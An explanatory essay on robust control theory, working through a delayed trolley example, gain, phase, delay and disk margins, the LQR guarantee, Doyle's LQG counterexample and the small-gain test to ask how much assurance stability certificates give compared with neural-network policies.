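# How much assurance classical robustness certificates give when the plant model is wrong

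## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a controller will keep a machine stable even if the machine differs, within stated limits, from the model used to design the controller. Control engineers have produced such proofs for decades, mostly for controllers simple enough to write down in a line or two. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to control robots, power systems and magnetically confined plasma. A persistent criticism of these networks is that they come without proofs. How serious that criticism is depends on how much assurance a proof about a model gives for the physical machine.

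### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the machine under control the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a rocket or a chemical reactor. A sensor measures the quantity to be controlled. The controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command, and an actuator (a motor, a valve, a heater) carries it out. The sensor then measures the plant's response, and the cycle repeats.

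*Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) begins with the Keck telescope in Hawaii, which was then under construction. Its ten-metre mirror is a mosaic of 36 hexagonal segments. Three pistons push on the back of each segment, and sensors in the gaps measure the relative displacement of neighbouring segments. The controller has to hold these displacements at precomputed values while the direction of gravity relative to the mirror changes as the telescope turns, the temperature drifts and the wind gusts. Nobody can work out the right pushes in advance because the gusts aren't known, so the controller uses feedback, which responds to the misalignment whatever its cause.

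A closed loop is stable if a system that starts near its resting point stays near it. Engineers usually also want asymptotic stability, which means that the system returns to that point. Feedback does not guarantee either property. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that a correction with the right sign can still do harm if it comes too late or is too strong.

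A delayed measurement can make a feedback controller unstable. In a simple example, a motor sets the speed of a trolley on a straight track. A camera measures the trolley's position, but the measurement reaches the controller $\tau$ seconds late. The controller commands a speed of $K$ times the measured distance to the mark, with $K = 2$ per second, so a measured distance of one metre produces a command of two metres per second. With no delay, the trolley glides to the mark and stops. With a long enough delay, the controller keeps driving the trolley forward after it has passed the mark, then drives it back too far, and each swing is wider than the last.

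### Transfer functions and loop gain

Engineers describe each component by its response to sine waves. If a sine wave enters a linear component whose properties do not change over time, the output, once start-up effects have passed, is a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller and shifted in time. The ratio of output amplitude to input amplitude is the component's gain at that frequency. The time shift, expressed as an angle with 360° to the full cycle, is its phase. Gain and phase across all frequencies make up the frequency response.

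A transfer function $P(s)$ describes the whole frequency response in one formula. Setting $s = j\omega$, where $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per second and $j$ is the square root of $-1$, gives a complex number whose length is the gain and whose angle is the phase. The trolley turns a speed into a position, so its transfer function is $1/s$, with gain $1/\omega$ and phase $-90°$. A slowly varying command therefore moves it farther than a rapidly varying one of the same amplitude. A delay of $\tau$ seconds has the transfer function $e^{-s\tau}$, which leaves the amplitude unchanged and shifts the phase by $-\omega\tau$ radians. Transfer functions of components in series multiply, so the trolley and its camera together have $P(s) = e^{-s\tau}/s$.

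Multiplying the plant by the controller $C(s)$, here just the number 2, gives the transfer function once round the loop, $L(s) = P(s)C(s)$. Its size at a given frequency is the loop gain. Two further quantities follow from it:

$$S = \frac{1}{1+L}, \qquad T = \frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad S + T = 1.$$

$S$ is the fraction of an outside disturbance that remains in the output, and $T$ is the fraction of the target signal, and of any sensor noise, that reaches it. At $\omega = 0.1$, about one cycle a minute, the trolley's loop gain is 20 and $S$ is about 0.05, so a sway of the track that would push the trolley ten centimetres off its mark pushes it only half a centimetre off. But $T$ is close to 1, so if the camera mount sways ten centimetres instead, the trolley follows it for nearly the whole distance. Because $S$ and $T$ always sum to one, feedback cannot make both small at the same frequency.

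Both formulas become infinite when $L = -1$, where the loop gain is one and the phase is $-180°$. The phase shift inverts a sine wave at that frequency, and the controller inverts it again by subtracting the measurement from the target, so the wave returns unchanged and sustains itself. For the trolley, the loop gain $2/\omega$ equals one at $\omega = 2$. The motion contributes $-90°$ of phase, so the delay must contribute another $-90°$, a lag of $\pi/2$ radians. This happens when $2\tau = \pi/2$, which gives a critical delay of about 0.785 seconds. Swings die out below this delay and grow above it. The difference between the actual delay and the critical delay is one kind of stability margin.

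### A proof with a condition attached

The designer of the trolley does not know the delay exactly. Suppose the nominal model, the one description for which she designs the controller, has a delay of 0.2 seconds, and she allows for anything between zero and 0.5. The collection of all trolleys with a delay in that range is her uncertainty set, $\mathcal{P}$. A robustness certificate for her controller is then the statement

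$$\text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}, \text{ the loop formed by } P \text{ and } C \text{ is stable.}$$

With $K = 2$ this is a theorem, because 0.5 is less than 0.785. Textbooks use the same form. Schuster (2020), in *System Identification and Robust Control*, derives conditions that must hold "for all perturbations in the uncertainty set". Doyle and colleagues write the plant as $y = (P + \Delta)u + n$, where $u$ is the input, $y$ the output, $n$ an unknown disturbance and $\Delta$ an unknown error in the model. They confine both unknowns to sets.

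A real trolley with a delay of 0.3 seconds belongs to the set, so the proof applies and the trolley is stable. Another, with a slower image processor and a delay of 0.6 seconds, lies outside the set. It is also stable, but the certificate gave no reason to expect that. A third, with a delay of 0.9 seconds, is unstable and swings off the end of the track. This failure doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only trolleys in the set.

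So the argument from certificate to machine has a theorem, an empirical premise and a conclusion. The theorem is the conditional above, and anyone competent can check it with a pencil. The premise is that the real plant belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, which is a matter of measurement and judgement. What people actually want is the conclusion, that this trolley will be stable, and it follows only if both of the others hold. (The controller on the machine must also be the $C$ of the proof. Code that runs slowly or a motor that hits its limit makes it a different one.)

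Doyle and colleagues distinguish the real physical system from three things that engineers put in its place: an idealised physical picture made of rigid masses and perfect resistors, the equations that natural laws give for that picture, and a simplified version of those equations that engineers can compute with. A proof concerns the equations. Applying it to the machine takes what they call a "leap of faith", which good modelling can make more manageable but not remove. An uncertainty set helps because it is much easier to believe that a delay is under half a second than that it is exactly 0.2 seconds.

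A larger uncertainty set is more likely to contain the real plant, but it makes the guarantee harder to prove. To cover delays of up to one second, the designer has to cut $K$ below about 1.57, which makes the trolley approach its mark more slowly. *Physical AI* notes more generally that no controller is robust to "unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary magnitude".

The guarantee can also be weaker than a return to the exact target. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) combines model error and outside disturbances into one bounded term, $w$. Under the robust stability it describes, the effect of the starting point fades with time, but an error remains whose limit depends on the largest $w$. This type of certificate is useful if the bound on $w$ is right, but if the bound is a guess, the region in which the machine is supposed to stay is also a guess.

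### Certificates, certification and assurance

Suppose the maker of a delivery drone proves that its autopilot keeps the drone stable with any payload up to two kilograms. That proof is a robustness certificate. If an aviation authority permits the drone to fly over a town, that permission is certification, and the authority would also have to examine the motors, batteries and software, which the proof does not cover. Assurance is justified confidence that the drone will behave acceptably. If a customer straps on three kilograms, the proof remains valid and the drone may still have its permit, but there is no longer assurance that it will fly acceptably.

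*Physical AI* applies the same distinction in its advice on what a credible assurance case needs. The theorem is one part of the case and has to connect to timing tests, bounds on the uncertainty, fault handling and a validated range of operating conditions.

### Neural policies

In machine learning, a feedback controller is called a policy, meaning a rule that takes the plant's current state, and sometimes a target, and returns a command. A neural policy computes the command with a neural network, which is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function. The largest robot policies have billions of adjustable numbers, compared with one in the trolley's controller.

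The usual way to set those numbers is reinforcement learning. The policy issues commands, a reward function scores what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers, $\theta$, so as to raise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(x_k, u_k)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward for giving command $u_k$ in state $x_k$ at step $k$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the method on a cart with a pole hinged to it. The policy can push the cart left, push it right or do nothing. The reward is high when the pole is upright and turning slowly and the cart is near the middle of its track, and a run ends when the cart goes out of bounds. During training the policy sometimes acts at random, since otherwise it might never hit on a better action. By the end it swings the pole up quickly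 and balances it.

This procedure yields no uncertainty set or proof. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which builds no model of the plant, as "none intrinsic".

Trial and error on a real robot is slow and hard on the robot, so roboticists commonly train the policy in a simulator before moving it to the hardware. Many vary the simulator's parameters during training, a technique called domain randomisation, to help the policy cope with the move. The simulator serves the same purpose as a classical designer's nominal model and can be wrong in the same ways, so a policy trained like this is as exposed to model error as the trolley is.

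### The claim under test

Many papers open by contrasting learned controllers with classical ones. In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) write that using reinforcement learning where safety is critical "remains challenging due to the lack of formal guarantees on safety and stability", whereas classical control theory "provides formal guarantees through analytic Lyapunov and barrier functions". A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that falls as the system settles, and a barrier function shows that the system never enters a forbidden region. They add that such functions are notoriously hard to find for the complicated tasks on which people use reinforcement learning. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) names "the lack of formal guarantees" as the main drawback of putting a neural network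 in the loop.

The slogan that classical controllers are certified and neural policies are not could be about which theorems exist, which controllers people have analysed, or how much confidence in the machine is justified. Whether it is true depends on which of these is meant.

The slogan is false as a statement about which theorems exist. In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) built neural policies that are provably stable under the same worst-case conditions as a conventional robust controller. *React to Surprises* (2025) aims to design a class of policies that all have robust stability built in. These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' statement that existing methods give guarantees only for fixed, ideal dynamics (an uncertainty set with a single member), because that statement is about certificates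 in which the Lyapunov function is itself a neural network. In the work of Donti and colleagues, only the policy is neural, and the Lyapunov function is an ordinary quadratic. A fairer complaint is that proofs for networks are hard to get. One reason, given in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), is that training uses a finite number of samples, while stability has to hold at every point of a continuous region.

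The most common classical controller is the PID controller, which adds up terms proportional to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Engineers can tune one with the Ziegler–Nichols rule, a rule of thumb from 1942, and *Physical AI* treats the result as a starting point that still needs validation on hardware. A loop tuned this way has no stated uncertainty set and so no robustness certificate. In a survey that the International Federation of Automatic Control reported in its newsletter (IFAC, 2019), PID came first for impact, and only about a fourth of respondents credited robust control with high impact. These results are weak evidence of how many working controllers have a certificate, because the survey did not count analysed loops and an engineer can run a robustness analysis on a PID controller, but they do make it unsafe to assume that most have one.

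Confidence in the machine itself depends on the empirical premise that it belongs to the set the proof covers. Wang and colleagues warn that a neural controller may become unsafe or unstable even after full verification against ideal dynamics, because the real next state can differ from the computed one. The same warning applies to the trolley. Donti and colleagues likewise say that robust control's guarantees are rigorous if someone can bound the uncertainty in the dynamics. A classical controller with a proof over a well-measured set has an advantage over an unanalysed neural policy, but the size of that advantage is much less clear if nobody has checked whether the machine belongs to the set.

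## Gain, phase and delay margins

The trolley with a camera delay of 0.2 seconds has a delay margin of 0.585 seconds, which is how much more delay it can take before it becomes unstable. A model can also be wrong about the strength or phase of the plant's response, and engineers compute a gain margin for the first error and a phase margin for the second. Engineers can read all three margins from the same plot.

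### The Nyquist curve

As $\omega$ rises from zero, the complex number $L(j\omega)$ traces the Nyquist curve in the plane. Each point's distance from the origin is the loop gain at that frequency, and its angle is the phase. If the curve passes through $-1$, the loop is on the edge of instability.

Nyquist's criterion determines which side of that edge a loop is on. If the open loop has no unstable modes, the closed loop is stable exactly when the curve does not encircle $-1$. MIT OpenCourseWare's *LQG Robustness* (2008) lecture notes give the general rule that the curve, with negative frequencies included, must encircle $-1$ counterclockwise once for each unstable open-loop mode. If the closed loop starts out stable and its gain, phase or delay changes gradually, it stays stable until the curve touches $-1$. A margin is how much one of these alone can change before that happens.

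As an example, give the trolley a sluggish motor that takes about a second to reach the commanded speed, and smooth the camera's signal over about a second. Each lag multiplies the loop by $1/(s+1)$. With no delay and a controller gain of 0.5, the loop is

$$L(s) = \frac{0.5}{s(s+1)^2}, \qquad |L(j\omega)| = \frac{0.5}{\omega(1+\omega^2)}, \qquad \text{phase} = -90^\circ - 2\arctan\omega.$$

A few points on its curve are:

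| Frequency (rad/s) | Loop gain | Phase | Distance from −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.40 | −113° | 2.22 |
| 0.424 | 1.00 | −136° | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | −152° | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −180° | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −217° | 0.96 |

**Gain margin.** Suppose the motor drives the trolley $k$ times as fast as the model predicts. This multiplies $L$ by $k$ at every frequency and leaves its phase unchanged, so the curve can reach $-1$ only where the phase is already $-180^\circ$. That requires $\arctan\omega = 45^\circ$, so $\omega = 1$. The gain there is $0.5/2 = 0.25$, so the curve reaches $-1$ when $k = 4$. To check this, the closed-loop characteristic equation is $s^3 + 2s^2 + s + 0.5k = 0$, which for $k = 4$ factors into $(s^2+1)(s+2) = 0$. The roots $s = \pm j$ correspond to an oscillation at 1 rad/s with constant amplitude.

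Engineers usually quote a gain margin of $k$ in decibels, as $20\log_{10} k$. A factor of 2 is about 6 dB, a factor of 4 is about 12 dB and a factor of 10 is 20 dB. This loop has no lower limit on gain, because a weaker motor only shrinks the curve towards the origin. A plant that is unstable without feedback has a lower limit, because too little gain fails to stabilize it.

**Phase margin.** A pure phase error rotates the whole curve about the origin, so only a point at distance one from the origin can land on $-1$. This distance is one at the crossover frequency, where the loop gain equals one. Here the crossover frequency solves $\omega^3 + \omega = 0.5$, so $\omega \approx 0.424$. The phase there is $-90^\circ - 2 \times 23.0^\circ \approx -136^\circ$, so the phase margin is about 44°.

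**Delay margin.** A delay of $\tau$ seconds rotates each point of the Nyquist curve clockwise by $\omega\tau$ radians, so it affects high frequencies most. The loop crosses over at 0.424 rad/s with a phase margin of 44°, or 0.769 radians, so a delay of $0.769/0.424 \approx 1.8$ seconds uses up that margin. With the same phase margin and a crossover frequency a hundred times higher, the loop would tolerate only 18 milliseconds. If the curve has several crossovers, the delay margin is the smallest delay that brings any of them to $-1$.

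The loop comfortably meets the common guideline of 6 dB and 30°. LTH (2018), the engineering faculty of Lund University, teaches a stricter rule of thumb, a gain margin above 2 and a phase margin above 45°, and the loop's phase margin is one degree too small to meet it. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) note in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* that gain and phase margins are part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations.

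### When gain and phase change together

The Nyquist curve is 0.75 from $-1$ at the two frequencies that determine the gain and phase margins. Between those frequencies, at 0.6 rad/s, it comes within 0.54. A model error that changes gain and phase together can move this part of the curve to $-1$ even when each change is well within its own margin.

Suppose the motor drives the trolley 46% faster than the model predicts and the camera is one second late. The loop could tolerate four times the gain alone, or a 1.8-second delay alone, but these two much smaller errors together bring it to the edge of instability. At 0.556 rad/s the nominal gain is 0.687, and $0.687 \times 1.46 \approx 1$. The nominal phase at that frequency is $-148^\circ$, and the delay subtracts another 32°, which brings it to $-180^\circ$.

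Real model errors usually affect both gain and phase. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, compare the measured responses of many hard disk drives with a simple design model. The model fits up to 2 or 3 rad/s (on a frequency scale normalised by the manufacturer), and above that the drives depart from it in both gain and phase. They also construct a loop that has a phase margin of 45° and a permitted gain range of 0.2 to 2.1, but whose Nyquist curve passes very close to $-1$. Constructing it requires a ratio of two seventh-degree polynomials. They argue that controllers designed by hand on graph paper had too few adjustable parameters to produce such a loop. An optimiser that searches a rich class of controllers can improve the gain and phase margins while reducing the loop's tolerance to simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

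The risk from simultaneous changes in gain and phase is easy to overstate for ordinary single loops. *Generalized Nyquist Criterion Limitations and Misconceptions for Frequency Domain Stability Analysis* (2026), a paper on power grids, argues that a loop with well-chosen gain and phase margins can typically tolerate such changes, and that the margins remain effective design tools. The exceptions matter most when no one has checked the loop's Nyquist curve.

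The disk margin covers both changes at once. Replace $L$ by $fL$, where $f$ is a complex number whose length is the change of gain and whose angle is the change of phase. No error means $f = 1$. Seiler and colleagues let $f$ take any value in the set

$$D(\alpha) = \left\{ \frac{1+\delta/2}{1-\delta/2} \; : \; |\delta| < \alpha \right\},$$

where $\delta$ is complex. For $\alpha$ below 2 this is a disk around $f = 1$ that allows the gain to rise and fall by the same factor. (They also treat lopsided disks.) The disk margin is the largest $\alpha$ for which the loop is stable for every $f$ in the set. Instability requires $fL = -1$ at some frequency, and solving that for $\delta$ gives

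$$\alpha_{\max} = \min_\omega \frac{2\,|1+L(j\omega)|}{|1-L(j\omega)|}.$$

For the trolley, writing $x = \omega^2$ turns the square of the fraction into

$$4\,\frac{\tfrac14 - x + 2x^2 + x^3}{\tfrac14 + 3x + 2x^2 + x^3},$$

which is smallest at $x \approx 0.309$, or $\omega \approx 0.556$. At that frequency $L = -0.584 - 0.363j$, so $|1+L| = 0.552$ and $|1-L| = 1.625$, and $\alpha_{\max} = 2 \times 0.552/1.625 \approx 0.68$. The disk meets the real axis at $(2-0.68)/(2+0.68) \approx 0.49$ and at its reciprocal, 2.03, and it allows up to $2\arctan(0.34) \approx 38^\circ$ of phase error if the gain is right. These are smaller than the separate margins of 4 and 44°, because the disk margin also guarantees stability for every combination inside the disk. The faster motor with the late camera lies exactly on its boundary.

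The smallest distance from the curve to $-1$, here 0.54, is another margin, called the modulus margin or vector margin. Since $S = 1/(1+L)$, the reciprocal of this distance is the peak of $|S|$. Near 0.6 rad/s, this loop therefore makes disturbances about 1.8 times larger than they would be without feedback.

Machines with several actuators bring a further complication. Seiler and colleagues take a simplified model of a spinning satellite with two inputs and test one input at a time, leaving the other at its nominal value. Each test gives an infinite gain margin and 90° of phase margin. But if the first actuator is 10% weak and the second 10% strong, the satellite is unstable. With actuator gains $g_1$ and $g_2$, stability requires

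$$g_1 g_2 + 100\,(g_1 - 1)(g_2 - 1) > 0.$$

The second term vanishes if either gain is one, so tests that vary one input at a time never reveal it. With gains of 0.9 and 1.1, the sum is $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$. The single-input margins were correctly computed as infinite, but the disk margin for both inputs together is about 0.1, which corresponds to a tolerance of about ten per cent (gains between 0.905 and 1.105).

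### The guarantee of the linear-quadratic regulator

So far the margins have been something to compute after the design is finished. One classical design method delivers good margins automatically. It works with the plant's state, the list of quantities that together determine how the plant will evolve, such as a position and a velocity. The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the controller that minimises

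$$\int_0^\infty \left( q\,z^2 + r\,u^2 \right) dt,$$

where $z$ is a combination of states that the designer wants to keep near zero, $u$ is the command, and the positive weights $q$ and $r$ set the price of error against the price of effort. For a linear model the best controller multiplies each state by a fixed number and adds up the results.

An identity due to Rudolf Kalman gives the margins. If $G(j\omega)$ is the response of $z$ to the command and $L$ is the loop as seen at the plant's input, then

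$$|1 + L(j\omega)|^2 = 1 + \frac{q}{r}\,|G(j\omega)|^2 \;\geq\; 1.$$

The curve therefore stays outside the circle of radius one centred on $-1$, which crosses the real axis at $-2$ and 0. Multiplying the gain by $k$ brings the loop to the edge of instability only if the original curve passes through $-1/k$. For every $k$ above one half, that point is inside the circle, so the gain can fall by up to half or rise without limit before the loop becomes unstable. Any point on the curve at distance one from the origin is also at least distance one from $-1$. If that second distance is exactly one, the point, the origin and $-1$ form an equilateral triangle and the phase margin is 60°. A greater distance gives a larger margin.

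MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) gives a stronger form of the result, in which the regulator tolerates any complex factor $f$ whose real part is at least one half, so gain and phase can change together. Safonov and Fan (1997) recount in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* that P. K. Wong proved the gain result for several simultaneous inputs in a 1975 master's thesis, and that Safonov and Michael Athans added the 60° phase margin in 1976.

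This kind of guarantee saves a lot of checking. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares controllers for an aircraft prone to rolling oscillations. Another design method gave margins as large as the regulator's in the case studied, but the regulator's margins are guaranteed at every flight condition that a production design has to cover.

The 60° phase margin does not guarantee much tolerance of delay. The delay margin is the phase margin divided by the crossover frequency, and penalizing error very heavily makes the crossover frequency very high. For the plant in Doyle's counterexample, described below, $q = 10^6$ and $r = 1$ give a phase margin of nearly 90° but a delay margin of only 1.6 milliseconds.

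The more serious restriction is that the controller needs a measurement of every state, which is rarely available in practice, according to MIT's lecture. The course's magnetic-levitation rig measures two of its three states, and its propeller arm measures only an angle.

### Doyle's counterexample

The standard remedy for missing measurements is an estimator, a copy of the model that runs in the controller. It receives the same commands as the plant, predicts the measurement, and corrects its estimated state by some multiple of the prediction error. The Kalman filter uses the best multiples for random noise of known strength. Feeding its estimates to the regulator gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. When applied to the model, this controller is stable and no other has a lower average cost.

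LQG did less well in realistic studies. Safonov and Fan recall a classified design for a Trident submarine in which an LQG controller made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft was also disappointing. They attribute these problems to inadequate attention to stability margins. It was still possible that LQG had some guaranteed margin, smaller than the regulator's, until Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that it has none.

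Doyle's plant has two states, one command and one measurement:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m\,u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

A dot means rate of change. The disturbance $w$ and the sensor noise $v$ are random, with strengths $\sigma$ and 1. The actuator's gain $m$ is exactly 1 in the model. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The controller minimises the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$.

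If both states are measured, the regulator is $u = -f(x_1+x_2)$ with $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$. When the gain is multiplied by $m$, the closed loop has the characteristic equation $s^2 + (mf-2)s + 1 = 0$ and is stable whenever $m > 2/f$. Since $f$ is always above 4, the loop is stable for any $m \geq 1/2$, as the theorem guarantees.

With only $y$ available, the controller uses the estimates $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ in place of the states. The Kalman filter corrects both by $d$ times the prediction error $y - \hat x_1$, where $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. The closed loop now has a fourth-degree polynomial, and stability requires all its coefficients to be positive. Two of them contain $m$:

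$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)df > 0, \qquad 1 + (1-m)df > 0.$$

The second condition gives $m < 1 + 1/(df)$. Since $d$ and $f$ both exceed 4, an actuator 6.25% stronger than the model destabilises this loop whatever $q$ and $\sigma$ the designer picks. With $q = \sigma = 1$, the upper gain margin is 1.056, and the loop also becomes unstable if $m$ falls below 0.92. An extra phase lag of 9° or a phase advance of 3.4° also destabilises it. The regulator with both states measured has a phase margin of 62° for the same weights. With $q = \sigma = 9600$, $d$ and $f$ are both 100, and the actuator can be at most 0.01% too strong.

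The mechanism is visible in the estimation errors $e_1 = x_1 - \hat x_1$ and $e_2 = x_2 - \hat x_2$. Leaving out the noise, they obey

$$\dot e_1 = (1-d)\,e_1 + e_2, \qquad \dot e_2 = -d\,e_1 + e_2 + (m-1)\,u.$$

When $m = 1$, the last term vanishes and the errors die out regardless of what the controller does, so engineers can design the regulator and the estimator separately. For any other $m$, the command affects the estimation error. The regulator multiplies the wrong estimate by $f$ and sends it back as a new command, while the estimator's large correction $d$ acts on the same mismatch. The error $m-1$ therefore appears multiplied by $df$ in the stability conditions.

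The Nyquist curve leads to the same conclusion. At zero frequency the loop is $L(0) = -df/(1+df)$, so its distance from $-1$ is only $1/(1+df)$. With $q = \sigma = 1$ that distance is 0.053, compared with at least 1 for the regulator. Increasing $q$ or $\sigma$ reduces it further. Doyle remarked that engineers had often regarded these adjustments, a lower penalty on control effort and a higher assumed disturbance, as ways to make a design less sensitive.

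The controller is optimal and provably stable, but a gain error of a few per cent can make it fail. The proofs of optimality and stability hold only for the exact model, and the cost function does not penalise a Nyquist curve that passes close to $-1$.

The example is small and somewhat contrived. One disturbance drives both states directly, and no choice of $q$ and $\sigma$ restores the margins under that assumption. If the designer instead assumes a very strong disturbance that enters only $x_2$, where the command acts, the phase margin returns to about 61°. This technique, called loop transfer recovery, sacrifices some performance on the original cost function, and Ursu and Toader show that it can also lose its robustness.

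Other plants show the same fragility. Doyle stated that stable plants can also have vanishing margins, and *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) describes a stable example that becomes arbitrarily fragile as one design parameter goes to zero. In the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, an LQG controller stabilizes a pendulum on a cart at the nominal gain, but the system becomes unstable if the gain changes slightly in either direction. The notes call this an extreme case and advise students to compute the margins of every design.

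The same advice applies to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. An algorithm that succeeds in minimising Doyle's cost produces a controller that behaves like Doyle's, because his controller is optimal for that cost. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) examines a discrete-time version of the example, in which the optimal loop is stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007 and has a phase margin of 0.07°.

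## Uncertainty sets and what the theorems prove about them

Each classical margin covers one regular kind of error, such as a fixed extra delay, but most model errors are less regular. For example, the trolley's model may be accurate to within a few per cent for slow movements and badly wrong for fast ones. Engineers therefore usually state the size of the possible error as a function of frequency.

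### The small-gain test

Let $P_0$ be the nominal model. The most common uncertainty set of this kind is

$$\mathcal{P} = \{\, P_0(1 + W\Delta) \; : \; \Delta \text{ stable}, \; |\Delta(j\omega)| \leq 1 \text{ at every } \omega \,\}.$$

The weight $W$, which engineers choose from measurements and judgement, gives the largest relative error at each frequency. Where $|W| = 0.2$, the plant's response may differ from the model's by up to 20%. The unknown part, $\Delta$, can be any stable transfer function with a gain of at most one, so the error can have any phase, and at each frequency the true response lies in a disk around the model's response. Engineers call this multiplicative uncertainty.

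With the true plant in place of the model, the loop becomes $(1+W\Delta)L$. A line of algebra gives

$$1 + (1+W\Delta)L = (1+L)(1 + W\Delta T), \qquad T = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Suppose the nominal loop is stable and $|WT| < 1$ at every frequency. Then $|W\Delta T| < 1$ for every allowed $\Delta$, so the second factor never reaches zero or encircles it. The true Nyquist curve therefore encircles $-1$ as many times as the nominal curve. Because $\Delta$ is stable, stability still requires the same number of encirclements, so the true loop is stable.

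Conversely, if $|WT|$ reaches one at some frequency, some permitted $\Delta$ has the right size and phase to make $W\Delta T = -1$ there, and that plant is on the edge of instability. So the controller stabilises every plant in the set if and only if $|WT| < 1$ at every frequency. This is called the small-gain test because it requires the loop that $\Delta$ forms with the rest of the system to have a gain below one. A wave then shrinks on every trip round that loop and dies out whatever its phase.

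The trolley with the sluggish motor and the smoothed camera signal has

$$L(s) = \frac{0.5}{s(s+1)^2}, \qquad T(s) = \frac{0.5}{s^3 + 2s^2 + s + 0.5}.$$

At each frequency, the loop tolerates a relative model error of up to $1/|T|$. This limit is lowest near 0.47 rad/s, where it is 0.74, and rises to 3 at 1 rad/s and 19 at 2 rad/s. Destabilizing the loop takes a much larger error well above its crossover frequency, where the controller barely responds, than near it.

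The requirement that $\Delta$ be stable is easy to overlook. A relative error of $0.01/(s-1)$ never exceeds one per cent in size, yet it adds an unstable mode to the plant. The Nyquist curve hardly moves, but stability now requires an encirclement that the curve does not make, so the loop is unstable. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, give a similar example with the error measured relative to the true plant instead of the model. They multiply the loop $9/(s+1)$ by $(s-1)/(s+1)$, which changes only the phase. The resulting error, $2/(s-1)$, is never more than a fifth of the size that the corresponding test allows. The closed loop is nevertheless unstable, because its characteristic equation, $s^2 + 11s - 8 = 0$, has a root at about $+0.68$.

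Even when applied correctly, the test can reject plants that the controller would stabilize, because the disk also includes plants the engineer did not intend to cover. A delay of $\tau$ seconds is a relative error of size $2|\sin(\omega\tau/2)|$. If $W$ is just large enough to cover every delay up to $\tau$, the trolley passes the test for $\tau$ up to about 1.49 seconds, although its true delay margin is 1.81 seconds. The test's limit is about a third of a second lower because the test must also guarantee stability for all the other plants in the disk, which have errors of the same size as the delay's but with a different phase.

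### A swinging load and a late camera

At 3 rad/s the denominator of $T$ is

$$(3j)^3 + 2(3j)^2 + 3j + 0.5 = -17.5 - 24j,$$

which has length 29.7. So $|T| = 0.5/29.7 = 0.0168$, and the loop tolerates a relative error of about 59 at this frequency. The true response may be roughly sixty times the modelled one.

Now let the camera track a load that hangs from the trolley on a cable 1.1 metres long, and suppose that the designer's model ignores the swinging. The load follows slow movements of the trolley faithfully, but it has a natural frequency of 3 rad/s and very little damping (a damping ratio of 0.005, so each full swing is only 3% smaller than the one before). This unmodelled mode multiplies the plant by

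$$M(s) = \frac{9}{s^2 + 0.03s + 9}, \qquad M(3j) = \frac{9}{0.09j} = -100j.$$

At 3 rad/s the load moves a hundred times as far as the trolley and lags it by a quarter of a cycle. The relative error, $M - 1 = -1 - 100j$, has a magnitude of about 100. This exceeds 59, so any set large enough to contain this plant fails the small-gain test.

The loop is stable all the same. At 3 rad/s the nominal loop is $0.5/(-18-24j) = -0.0100 + 0.0133j$, and multiplying by $-100j$ gives $1.33 + 1.00j$. The loop gain there is 1.67, which is above one, but the phase is 37°, so the point lies on the far side of the origin from $-1$. Close to the resonance the Nyquist curve swings out in a rough circle to that point and back again without going near $-1$. The characteristic equation confirms this:

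$$s^5 + 2.03s^4 + 10.06s^3 + 18.03s^2 + 9s + 4.5 = 0.$$

Routh's test is a hand procedure that counts unstable roots by the sign changes in a column of numbers. Here the column is 1, 2.03, 1.18, 6.34, 5.95 and 4.5, which has no sign changes, so there are no unstable roots. With feedback, the swinging dies away more than twice as fast as without it.

A camera delay of 1.26 seconds without the hanging load is also harmless, because it is below the delay margin and passes the small-gain test, with $|WT|$ at most 0.85.

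With both errors present, the delay rotates the loop's value at 3 rad/s clockwise by $3 \times 1.26 = 3.78$ radians, or 217°. The phase goes from 37° to $-180°$ and the gain stays at 1.67. The circle that used to point away from $-1$ now encloses it, so an oscillation at about 3 rad/s doubles in amplitude roughly every 70 seconds.

| Change to the plant | Relative error at 3 rad/s | Loop gain at 3 rad/s | Phase at 3 rad/s | Closed loop |
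|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.017 | 127° | Stable |
| Hanging load | 100 | 1.67 | 37° | Stable |
| Delay of 1.26 s | 1.9 | 0.017 | −90° | Stable |
| Both | 99 | 1.67 | −180° | Unstable |

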